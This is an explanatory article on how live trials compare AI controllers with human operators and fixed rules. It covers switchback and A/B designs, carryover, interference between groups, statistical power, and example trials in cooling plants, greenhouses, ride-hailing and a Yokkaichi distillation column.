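# Live trials of AI controllers against human operators, and what short trials can show about safety

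## What a live trial of an AI controller is

An AI controller is a learned system whose outputs change a physical process, either directly or through a person who carries them out. A live trial runs the controller on a real road, building, bus route or section of airspace for a limited time, so that engineers can compare it with whatever runs the process now. Many controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward for results such as shorter waits or cheaper heating.

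The applications vary. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sets the speed limits on a highway near Nashville. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heat pump and underfloor heating in an occupied house. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) reports a test on two Chicago bus routes of a system that worked out how long a bus should wait at a stop to keep the gaps between buses even. SMART, a tool from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, predicts traffic flows and recommends routes and departure times before flights leave, according to the FAA's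 *SMART One Pager*.

The human operator is the trained person who normally runs the process, usually with some automation already in place. Examples include staff in a highway traffic management center, the building engineer in an office block, and the terminal supervisor on a bus route. In aviation, the operator is the air traffic controller, and people in that field often just say "controller" to mean the human.

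An A/B test compares two controllers by letting chance or a fixed schedule decide which one runs each unit of time or space. A highway agency might choose at random each day between speed limits set by an AI and those set by its operators. A landlord might give the AI half the floors of an office, a bus company might alternate weeks, and an air traffic service might switch a planning tool on for some days and off for others. Using chance or a schedule stops anyone from giving the AI the easy days. Many live trials do neither. Rodriguez and colleagues compared each Chicago pilot with the two weeks before it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have affected the result. Trials also tend to be short. Of the 14 earlier bus and rail trials that Rodriguez and colleagues list, 11 lasted four weeks or less.

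### From simulator to ordinary service

The usual order of testing is simulation, shadow mode, advisory mode, closed loop with fixed safety rules, and wider use. Few projects follow it exactly. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, sets out a plan that goes from a simulator to a small physical cooling rig, then to shadow mode, then to supervised control of a non-critical part of a real data center, with no advisory stage.

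AI controllers are tested in simulation first because trial and error could disrupt an occupied building or people's commutes. A simulator can model a whole winter in an afternoon, give two controllers identical weather and demand, and let one fail badly without real-world consequences. The better simulators are digital twins, which are models that engineers fit to data from one particular site. A British project called Bluebird built a digital twin of UK airspace. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project's researchers adapted the assessment that NATS, the UK's main air traffic provider, uses for trainees on its Basic course. This assessment is closer to the job than most academic benchmarks, but the course teaches fundamentals and is far less demanding than a working shift.

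Most research ends at this stage. Wang and Hong, in an earlier review that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites, found that only 11% of the studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building. For language models in traffic operations the share is smaller still. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, sorted 127 reports and found 97 offline or simulation tests, one bounded live pilot and no case of sustained routine operation. (The rest were designs and demonstrations.)

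A controller can do well in a simulator partly because it was trained in that simulator. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that controlling traffic signals on a real street can differ from doing so in a simulator: sensors miss or miscount vehicles, a signal may have to finish a countdown before it changes, drivers behave differently in rain or snow, and the agency may care about emissions or safety when the training reward left them out. The researchers introduced each mismatch separately. Every one made the controller perform worse, and delayed action had the largest effect. They used a second, altered simulator in place of a real street, so the result shows that these controllers are sensitive to such mismatches, but the size of the loss on a real street could be quite different.

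In shadow mode the AI computes actions from live data and nobody carries them out. Unlike in simulation, engineers can test the AI on the real data stream, with its dead sensors, late messages and situations that no one thought to model. They can also see how often the AI would have acted differently from the person on duty. Bluebird plans trials of this sort, according to Aerospace America. The AI will send instructions to digital copies of aircraft, and the team will compare its performance with that of the human controllers at the London Area Control Centre. Shadow mode cannot show what the AI's own actions would have led to in the real airspace. If the AI turns a digital aircraft left while the real one flies straight on, everything after that depends on how well the digital copy models flight.

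In advisory mode, which SMART uses, the AI recommends and a person decides. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output, which draws on about 200 data streams, and forward scheduling recommendations to a national command center. The recommendations then go to local facilities, where managers choose whether to act on them. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

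This stage shows how people respond to the AI's advice. In the Chicago pilots, supervisors passed the software's advice to the drivers, who followed 35% of the recorded instructions in the first pilot and 57% in the second. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected some noncompliance and had trained the software in a simulator where buses held for anywhere between half and all of the instructed time. But that range was an assumption, and the actual figures could only come from real drivers. A result in advisory mode therefore reflects both the AI and the people who relay and carry out its advice, since drivers may ignore good recommendations and supervisors may catch bad ones before they do harm.

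In closed loop, the AI's actions take effect without a person approving each one. Engineers normally add fixed rules that can override the AI by replacing its action with another. Closed loop also introduces feedback, because the AI's actions affect the conditions it faces an hour or a day later.

An AI controller that does well in simulation can do worse on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Technical University of Darmstadt of an AI controller for a research factory's heating network. Over 90 simulated days, the AI ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the factory's existing rules. Over three days on the real equipment, the AI cost 8.6 cents and the rules 8.3. The supply temperature fell short by 0.9 kelvin under the AI and 1.1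 under the rules in the simulator, and by 3.5 and 1.1 in reality. The results changed this much even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator on measurements from the plant. Three days is a tiny sample, and the two real runs started from different conditions, so the gap in cost could easily be luck. The temperature result is harder to attribute to luck, and the simulated figures gave no sign of it.

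Wider use means more sites, more seasons, and staff who did not volunteer for a trial. Only wider use provides enough operating time for rare events to show up in the counts. It does not have to come after closed-loop control. Li and colleagues rate how far a system has been tested separately from how much authority it has. SMART has little authority but is very widely used. It went live around Washington on September 21, 2026, with a 90-day evaluation planned, and the FAA announced its expansion to all 22 en route centers fifty days later, on November 10. The Darmstadt controller commanded a plant directly, but for three days at one site.

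### Better on average, within limits, or safer

Reports of live trials tend to combine three claims: that the AI performs better on average, that it breached no operating limit, and that it leads to fewer accidents, or at least no more. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues covers how often fixed rules overrode the AI, the accuracy of its warnings, and crash rates in a few lines. These claims need different data, and a trial can provide excellent evidence for one and almost none for another.

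A claim about average performance requires an outcome that can be measured every day, such as minutes of delay or cents per kilowatt-hour. It also requires comparable conditions under both controllers and enough days for ordinary variation to even out. In the first Chicago pilot, the average wait in the evening peak fell from 8.3 to 6.6 minutes. But evening buses also made about 6% more trips during the pilot than before it, which by itself shortens waits. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compared days with similar numbers of trips, and waits were still shorter on the pilot days.

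A claim that an AI controller stays within operating limits depends on its worst moments, which an average can hide completely. To test the claim, engineers have to write the limits down before the trial and keep a log detailed enough to catch a short breach. At Darmstadt, the middle of the buffer tank had to stay between 45 and 85 °C while the factory was in production mode, and the old rules took over automatically whenever the temperature left that range. Records of these overrides are part of the evidence, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the AI kept within the limits or a fixed rule kept pulling it back. The claim doesn't strictly require a comparison with human operators, because the limit is the same whoever is in charge. But it covers only the conditions that came up during the trial, so a trial in a mild spring gives little evidence about a cold snap. Staying within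 limits also doesn't rule out accidents, since cars can crash on a road where every displayed speed limit is a permitted one.

To compare accidents under two controllers, engineers need a count for each, a definition of "accident" that stays the same throughout the trial, and a record of how much operation each count covers. Claiming that one controller has fewer accidents is different from claiming that it has no more than the other. To support the second claim, engineers must say in advance how much worse would still be acceptable, then show that the data rule out anything beyond that margin. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. A trial without accidents can support either claim only if it covers a great deal of operation.

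The argument over SMART illustrates this point, because the people involved are addressing different questions. In October 2026 more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Ryan reports that, according to the November announcement, the system had helped reroute 180 flights and had saved each of them an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure performance, so even if they are correct, they don't answer the lawmakers' questions.

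### Exposure, confidence intervals and power

Exposure is the amount of operation in which an accident could have happened. Road engineers usually count it in vehicle-miles and airlines in flights or flight hours, while the manager of a single plant might count site-days. Two accidents in 100 days is a rate 100 times higher than two in 10,000 days. The unit has to fit the hazard. Hours are a poor unit for bus collisions, for example, because a bus standing at its terminal adds hours to the log with almost no chance of a collision.

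Suppose a trial finds one minute less delay on AI days than on human days. If the same people repeated the trial at the same site, they would get a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such repetitions. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 minutes saved, the data fit a small or a large saving, but fit poorly with no saving. If it runs from half a minute lost to two and a half minutes saved, the AI may have increased delay, and the trial cannot show whether it did. The estimate is one minute in both cases, so it is hard to use without its interval.

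Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 80% power for a one-minute saving, four out of five such trials would detect the saving. Power increases with the number of days and the size of the effect, and decreases with day-to-day variation. For accidents, it depends mostly on how many the trial is expected to record. When power is low, the most likely result is "no significant difference", which means only that the trial could not distinguish the two controllers, though readers often take it to mean that they are equally safe.

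### A 42-day trial at one site

A trial might last 42 days at a single site, such as a stretch of highway, a bus route or a cooling plant. The AI controls the site for 21 full days and the human operators for the other 21, with handovers at a quiet hour of the night. The organizers can assign the days at random while ensuring that each side gets three of the six Mondays, three of the six Tuesdays and so on. On its days, the AI runs in closed loop within fixed safety rules, and the staff on duty can override it. On the other days, the operators run the site as they always do, with their usual automation.

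The organizers record accidents, which are rare, and a routine daily measure, which is the average delay per vehicle or passenger or, at a cooling plant, the energy used. The AI may issue thousands of commands a day, but whole days are assigned at random to the AI or the human operators, so the comparison of delay uses 21 daily figures from each side. The accident comparison also covers 21 site-days on each side. This is a long test by the standard of the bus and rail trials, but at most sites the accident count will be zero on both sides.

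## How control is divided between the AI and its comparator

In the 42-day trial, the AI and the human operators alternate days. Running both at once would be fairer, because they would face the same weather and traffic, but most sites have only one thing to control. A cooling plant sends out one stream of chilled water, and a stretch of highway can show drivers only one speed limit at a time. To run both controllers together, the organizers have to split the building, the passengers or the vehicles into two groups. The controller of one group then usually affects the results of the other, which statisticians call interference.

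### Interference between groups

When two controllers run different parts of a building, they can interfere with each other because heat passes through the walls between them. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in a small Indiana building over five very cold days. An optimizing controller ran a quarter of the floor area and a default controller ran the rest. Heating the optimized quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But the controller saved money by letting its quarter get colder, so heat leaked in from the other three quarters, where the heating bill rose by $1.21. The whole building's heating bill fell by 62 cents, or about 1.5%.

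The size of this error depends on how easily heat passes between neighboring zones compared with the outdoors. The simulated zone exchanged heat twice as easily with its neighbor as with the outdoors, which made the apparent saving about three times the real one. If a controller runs only rooms with no outside walls, the whole apparent saving is fictitious. Khabbazi and Kircher note that 46 of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings described trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighboring zones. An office trial that gives the AI half the floors has the same problem, though a smaller one if the floors are well insulated from each other.

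In ride-hailing trials, interference arises because both groups of passengers share the same drivers. *Evaluating Dynamic Conditional Quantile Treatment Effects with Applications in Ridesharing* (2023), which analyzes data from the Chinese company DiDi, gives the example of a city with ten regions. A passenger in region 6 wants a ride, three drivers are waiting in region 3, and one is waiting in region 10. If the dispatch software sends the driver from region 10, all three drivers in region 3 stay free for later requests. Suppose a company tests software that dispatches this way on half its passengers. The drivers it keeps free can also pick up the other half, whose service improves too, so the difference between the halves understates the benefit. The difference can also overstate the benefit if the new software assigns the best-placed drivers to its own passengers and the others wait longer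 as a result.

For this reason, the American company Lyft ruled out splitting its users when it tested a learned matching algorithm, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021), which covers other live tests at Lyft, warns that this distortion can make simple estimates wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Drivers on a highway interfere with each other even more directly. If half the cars follow an AI's advice to slow down, the cars behind them slow down too.

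### Assignment by vehicle, by site and by date

Assigning vehicles at random still makes sense where they rarely meet, and it provides many more units than a single site does. Where they do meet, organizers can measure the interference by varying how many vehicles the AI advises. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Yu, Ma and Liu, 2025) proposes a design with two random draws. On a highway, the first draw would decide whether the AI advises, say, 20% or 80% of vehicles that day, and the second would pick the vehicles. Comparing advised with unadvised vehicles on the same kind of day gives the direct effect of the advice. Comparing unadvised vehicles across the two kinds of day gives the effect of advising more of the other vehicles. The method assumes that only the share of advised vehicles matters. This assumption fits vaccination, one of the paper's examples,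 better than traffic, where the car directly in front matters far more than one a mile away.

A company with many sites can give some to the AI and leave the rest to their operators. Both groups then run through the same weeks, and if each site keeps its controller throughout, there are no handovers. With only two sites, though, the AI's effect can't be separated from ordinary differences between the sites. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, combine assignment by unit, such as a site, with assignment by time. In their design, a fixed share of units gets the new treatment at every moment, and each unit gets it for the same number of periods. For product listings in an online shop, this balanced design gave more precise estimates than assigning listings once or switching them independently. It still requires that one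 unit's treatment not affect another's results. Neighboring traffic signals do affect each other, so they would have to switch together as a cluster, which leaves fewer units to assign.

A before-and-after comparison, like those in the Chicago bus pilots, is popular because it needs only one site and one handover. But Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* that two controllers cannot be tested under equivalent conditions over hours, days or weeks, because weather and occupancy change, so they propose statistical corrections. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) used corrections of this kind to compare 8 days under a learning-based controller with 22 days under the manufacturer's default. The estimated saving was 1.53 megawatt-hours a day, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning that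 chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the p-value depends on the correction being right, and a correction can account only for the influences it includes.

### How a switchback works

A switchback gives the whole site to one controller at a time and passes control back and forth. Everyone in the system is under the same controller at any moment, so there are no simultaneous groups to interfere with each other. Agricultural researchers were using the method by about 1940, alternating the diets of individual dairy cows and measuring their milk (Hu and Wager, 2022, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*).

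DiDi used a switchback to test a dispatch algorithm that it had trained by reinforcement learning. For two weeks, it switched dispatch in five cities between the new algorithm and its standard one every three hours (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*). The standard algorithm was short-sighted because it ignored where a trip would leave the driver. Total driver income was 2.0% higher under the new algorithm in the best city and 0.7% lower in the worst, with a weighted average gain of 1.3%. Income rose in all three larger cities. The researchers suspect that short-sighted dispatch already works well in small cities, where drivers and passengers are sparse.

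These figures may understate the benefit, because a switchback replaces interference between groups with interference over time. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) notes that a dispatch decision affects where drivers will be later as well as who gets a ride now. The standard algorithm therefore starts its turns with drivers the new one has positioned well, while the new algorithm starts with drivers the standard one has positioned poorly. Hu and Wager show that ignoring such carryover, meaning an effect of one controller that persists after the other has taken over, can make a far-sighted algorithm look much less useful than it is.

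At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the learned algorithm took over. If DiDi's cities respond as slowly, measures there were still settling for most of each three-hour block. DiDi later put its algorithm into full service in one city, and a major performance metric improved by 5.3% in a before-and-after comparison with places that had not changed. This fits the idea that the switchback missed part of the benefit, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one city and a different kind of comparison.

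Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out how to design a switchback when carryover is present. They divide the trial into periods, such as days, and consider every possible schedule. A four-day trial has 16 schedules. The delay the site would have had on a given day under a given schedule is called a potential outcome. The trial follows only one schedule, so it reveals only one potential outcome per day.

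Two assumptions make the problem manageable. Today's outcome must not depend on who will be in charge tomorrow (non-anticipation), and it may depend on who was in charge earlier, but only up to *m* periods back. The number *m* is the order of the carryover. If *m* is 1, only today's and yesterday's assignments matter, and a day counts as a clean observation of the AI only if the AI also ran the site the day before. The quantity to estimate is the average difference between running the AI all the time and running the comparator all the time:

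$$\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left[Y_t(\text{AI throughout}) - Y_t(\text{comparator throughout})\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of periods and *Y* is the outcome. The estimator of Bojinov and colleagues keeps the clean days and discards the mixed ones. It then divides each clean outcome by the probability that the random schedule would produce that history, so less likely histories get more weight.

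Switching controllers too often can hide the AI's effect. Suppose that delay averages 9 minutes on the first day after any handover and, from the second day, 10 minutes under the human operators and 8 under the AI. The AI's true effect is then 2 minutes less delay. If the controllers alternate daily, every day follows a handover, so delay averages 9 minutes under both and the trial finds no difference. With two-day blocks, the AI averages 8.5 minutes and the humans 9.5, which is half the true effect. If the analysts drop the first day of each block, they get the correct averages of 8 and 10.

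In a four-day trial, one coin toss could choose the controller for the first two days and another could choose it for the last two. Day 1 is excluded because its result depends on what happened before the trial. Days 2 and 4 each have a one-in-two chance of a clean AI history, so each gets a weight of 2. Day 3 has a clean history only if both tosses choose the same controller. The chance that both choose the AI is one in four, so day 3 gets a weight of 4.

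| Schedule | Calculation | Estimated effect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, AI, AI, AI | (2×8 + 4×8 + 2×8) / 3 | +21.3 |
| AI, AI, human, human | (2×8 − 2×10) / 3 | −1.3 |
| human, human, AI, AI | (2×8 − 2×10) / 3 | −1.3 |
| human, human, human, human | −(2×10 + 4×10 + 2×10) / 3 | −26.7 |

The four schedules are equally likely and their estimates average exactly −2, so the estimator is unbiased, but a single trial can still give +21. If both tosses pick the same controller, the trial has no measurements of the other to compare it with. Fixing this requires more tosses, not just more measurements within each block. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a fare experiment with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provides only 20 independent assignments.

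Shorter blocks allow more coin tosses but leave fewer periods with a clean history. Bojinov and colleagues prove that, for the least favorable set of outcomes, the best plan is to toss a fair coin every *m* periods, with a first and last block of twice that length. In a 42-day trial, their rule gives 40 tosses if carryover lasts one day, 19 if it lasts two days, and 4 if it lasts a week. Longer carryover therefore leaves far fewer independent assignments, although a little over half the days can be expected to have a clean history in all three cases.

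Nobody knows *m* in advance, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. In one simulation by Bojinov and colleagues, carryover lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. A design that assumed one period gave an average estimate of 2, while a design that assumed three got the average right but had about 50% more variance than one with the correct assumption. *m* can be estimated from data, but the paper suggests a trial more than 100 times as long as the carryover for each test. At that rate, a 42-day trial could test for a carryover of a few hours but not one of a day.

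Carryover may also fade gradually without reaching a clear end, as Hu and Wager assume. Analysts usually deal with this by using a burn-in period, discarding the data from the first hours after each handover. In Hu and Wager's model, a trial that keeps all its data has to be about eight times as long to halve its error. With a suitable burn-in and a stable effect, about four times as long is enough. But if every handover is at midnight, the burn-in always removes the hours just after midnight, and the result doesn't measure how the AI performs then.

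Tests on ride-hailing data also suggest that no block length is best everywhere. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) ran simulations built from 40 days of records. Frequent switching worked best when carryover was small, and alternating whole days worked better when it was large. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) used earlier experiments to choose a design. The best design had random blocks averaging twice the length of the existing fixed ones and cut the mean squared error by 33%.

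### The DeepMind and Trane cooling trials

Two of the most fully described switchbacks of an AI controller on physical equipment come from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-systems company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two three-month trials, one at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and one at a commercial complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites the AI controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water that in turn cools the air. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and which equipment to run, within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions.

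The comparator was the plant's "sequence of operations", a set of programmed rules for starting equipment and choosing settings. Control alternated daily between the AI and these rules, so that both would run in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and by building load, which is the amount of heat the plant has to remove. They compared the AI with the rules within each band and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant had spent in it. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on building conditions about as often as the rules did.

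This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a hot week affected both controllers about equally, and the bands accounted for much of the remaining difference. Matching on load is riskier than matching on weather, however, because the controller can influence load. If a controller cools a building too little in the afternoon, the plant records a lower load, and some of the heat stays in the walls until the next day.

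Whether two hours was enough depends on how long the effects of the AI's actions last. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, so two hours is ample. Rotating the order in which the chillers start has effects over weeks, which daily alternation could not have isolated. The team had left that decision out of the AI's control because its effects take so much longer than those of the other decisions.

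The AI's advantage also grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues could not determine why. One possible explanation is that the AI learned from retraining every day on the data so far. Two others are that engineers fixed software problems and that the weather cooled toward autumn, when the plant had spare capacity and the AI had more choices. The team also relaxed some limits that had proved too tight, and staff made several changes to the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment. The 9% and 13% are therefore averages over a system that kept changing. Separating the causes would have required running different versions of the AI for long enough to meet a range of conditions, which the researchers considered infeasible in the time they had.

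The weather also matters because the AI saved more in cool weather and at low load, so the overall figure depends on how often those conditions occurred. Suppose a controller saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. The measured saving would be 12% if 70% of the trial's hours were mild, but 8% if only 30% were. Hu and Wager make the same point about switchbacks in general.

Trane had also retuned the rules before the trials to improve their performance. Luo and colleagues conclude that the AI would probably save more against an average plant. That is plausible, but retuning the rules alone would achieve some of the saving at such a plant. The trials did not compare the AI with a person at the controls.

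### Fixed alternation or random assignment

Daily alternation is easy to run, and because a week has an odd number of days, it also balances weekdays. If the AI has this Monday, the rules have the next one. But a fixed schedule can line up with another cycle. If two crews alternate 24-hour shifts, the AI always works with the same crew. If control changes weekly, the AI may get every delivery week or every payday. This can also happen within a day. Three-hour blocks starting at midnight divide the day into eight, an even number, so alternating them would give one controller 6 to 9 every morning and the other 3 to 6 every afternoon. *Evaluating Dynamic Conditional Quantile Treatment Effects with Applications in Ridesharing* describes an experiment in which DiDi reversed the order on the second day, so that each time slot came under both policies.

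Strict alternation also makes carryover hard to detect. Every AI day follows a comparator day, so analysts have no AI days without a handover for comparison. If carryover lasts a full day, the estimator of Bojinov and colleagues has no usable data. Random assignment solves this because the same controller often runs two days in a row. Hu and Wager use those days to make up for the hours dropped as burn-in. When a day starts without a handover, analysts can keep its first hours and count them double. In the 42-day trial, random assignment would produce 20 or 21 handovers on average, compared with 41 under strict alternation. Dropping the two hours after each handover would then remove about 4% of the data instead of 8%.

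Pure coin tossing may give the AI most of the weekends. Lyft used a compromise. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, a random draw assigns the first hour of each pair, the second hour goes to the other algorithm, and the assignments are reversed the following week. Each region has its own draws. Because the measures were slow to settle, a reliable result required blocks of more than four hours, which meant fewer blocks per week and longer experiments. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) also makes the length of each block random.

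Organizers can check a schedule before the trial by applying it to old data from a period when only one controller was running. Any "effect" must come from chance or from the schedule. DiDi ran live versions of this check, called A/A tests, alongside two-week trials in which policies alternated every half hour. According to *Policy Evaluation for Temporal and/or Spatial Dependent Experiments* (2022), the statistical test correctly found no effect in any of the A/A tests.

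A fixed schedule also lets people prepare. Bojinov and colleagues can assume non-anticipation in ride-hailing because passengers do not know the next hour's price. A building engineer who knows that the AI takes over at midnight might chill extra water beforehand, or leave a difficult repair for an AI day. Even a harmless preference about when to do maintenance can bias the result. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller becomes more efficient as soon as staff clean its heat exchanger, so cleaning favours whoever is in control afterwards. Liu and Zhong test for anticipation by checking whether outcomes in one period depend on which controller is scheduled for the next. Their test needs a random schedule, because under fixed alternation each controller is always followed by the other.

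The simplest protection is to draw the schedule in advance and reveal each day's assignment only at the handover. This is hard if an AI day needs an extra engineer on the roster. Balancing the schedule also makes it easier to predict. Each side in the 42-day trial gets three of each weekday, so anyone who has kept count for five weeks can work out the sixth. The organizers could instead give the AI two, three or four of each weekday. Most of the last week would then remain unpredictable, though the two sides might get slightly different mixes of days.

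## What the human side of the comparison consists of

The human operators run the site on 21 of the 42 days. They might be the company's most experienced people at full strength, or a tired crew with one member off sick. The trial compares the AI with whoever is on duty, so "better than human operators" has no fixed meaning unless the organizers report who the operators were, what tools and other duties they had, and whether they knew they were being measured.

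### Which operators, and what they were trying to do

Suppose three crews share the human days equally, and delays average 9 minutes under the first crew, 10 under the second and 11 under the third. An AI that averages 9.5 minutes is half a minute better than the crews' average but half a minute worse than the best crew. If managers roster their strongest people for the trial, the human days go better than ordinary service and the trial understates the AI's advantage. If they roster trainees or relief staff, the trial overstates it. The normal roster is usually the right comparison for a decision about adoption, since that is what the AI would replace.

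The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks built a system to run part of a petrochemical plant in Kawasaki, Japan. In an article on a two-day trial, *ENEOS and PFN achieve breakthrough in autonomous plant operation*, Chemical Engineering reports that the companies expected the system to make the plant less dependent on operators' varying skill levels. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports higher economy and efficiency than manual operation. But if operators' skill varies enough to matter, the size of that advantage depends on which operators' shifts the companies used for comparison.

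The meaning of "reference" can change within one series of trials. Wageningen University & Research (WUR) in the Netherlands runs the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which each team's algorithm controls a 96-square-meter greenhouse compartment and another compartment serves as the reference. Experienced growers ran the reference in the first two editions, and the organizers ran it in the third. In the fourth, an algorithm written by Maree, Zhang and colleagues (*Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, 2025) controlled it, so a team that beat the reference had not beaten a human grower.

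The growers' record is mixed. They came second in the 2018 cucumber trial, behind an AI team with 6% more yield and 17% more net profit, according to Greenhouse Grower's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge Winner on the Power of Artificial Intelligence*. They came last in the six-month cherry tomato trial of 2020. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports a net profit of €3.10 per square meter for the growers and €6.86 for the winning AI team. Yet the growers' harvest was among the largest, and they would have finished near the top if the organizers had scored the trial on yield. They had used the most heat, and late in the season they doubled the number of stems, which raised both the yield and the labor costs.

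The contest was fair in that the growers knew the prices in advance. In other trials the two sides have different goals. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) compared new pricing software at the fashion retailer Zalando with an earlier mix of algorithms, rules and manual analysis. The new system earned about 6% more profit across 23 A/B tests, but it aimed directly at profit and revenue, while the old approach had aimed at an average level of discount. Some of the gain may come from the change of target, which the staff could also have adopted.

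### Tools, workload and being watched

Human operators normally work with alarms, forecasts and automatic control loops. Removing any of these for the trial favors the AI, while improving them beforehand, as Trane did when it retuned its cooling rules, favors the baseline. Extra sensors can also affect the comparison. In the tomato trial, the AI teams could add their own instruments, such as sap-flow meters and thermal cameras. If only the AI receives these readings, the trial measures the combined effect of the software and the sensors. Giving operators the same readings separates the software's effect from that of the sensors.

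Workload is harder to equalize, because an operator may also be answering phones, issuing work permits and watching three other units. Relieving operators of these duties during the trial makes the human side look better than usual, while extra paperwork on human days makes it look worse. If the AI takes over a tedious task and the crew stays the same size, the crew has more time to notice a leaking pump, which improves the results for the AI days. This benefit is real, but it disappears if the company later cuts the crew.

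The choice of shifts also affects the comparison. A trial that runs only from nine to five compares the AI with people at their most alert and misses any advantage it has at four in the morning. If the AI gets mostly nights, light traffic will make it look better than it is. Assigning full days, as in the 42-day trial, avoids both problems.

People often work more carefully when they know they are being measured, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. On days when human operators are in control, this makes the AI's advantage look smaller than it would be in ordinary service. But the same operators supervise the AI on its days, and their extra vigilance then makes the AI look safer, so an accident comparison can be biased in either direction. Operators who expect to lose their jobs if the AI does well have a further reason to excel on their own days and to be slow to help on the AI's.

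The trial can't have influenced how operators behaved before it was announced, but using records from that period as the comparator brings back the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. The records are more useful for checking whether the trial has changed the operators' behavior. It probably has if, during the trial, they do much better on the days they are in control than they did a few months earlier in similar conditions.

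### The chemical-plant trial at Yokkaichi

In early 2022 an AI controller took over a distillation column that operators had been controlling by hand at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The AI is a different system from the one at Kawasaki. The plant then belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. About every 15 minutes, operators adjusted two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance, and conventional automatic control had not been able to correct for them.

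Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, developed the reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers trained it in a simulator of the plant and checked its behavior against past and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI then ran in closed loop for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Fixed rules limited its actions, the plant's existing safety systems stayed on, and operators could stop it at any time.

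Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met the required standards, and Control Global adds that no operator had to take over. This is good evidence that the AI could do the job for five winter weeks, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with the operators, because the trial included no days under human control. The 2022 announcement promises a comparison with conventional control but gives no figures for either side. Five weeks without substandard product would mean very little unless the operators usually made some in that time.

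A year later, Yokogawa (2023) reported that over nearly a year of operation the AI had cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving is 40% of that steam, not of the plant's total. The figure also compares periods before and after the AI took over, with a maintenance shutdown in between. Weather alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the announcement does not separate the AI's effect from that of other changes at the plant.

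The choice of task also favored the AI. ENEOS Materials looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment and passed over those that conventional automation already handled well. This is a sensible way to introduce a new technology, but it means the result applies to a job that people found awkward because, according to one of the plant's staff, a person cannot operate both valves at once.

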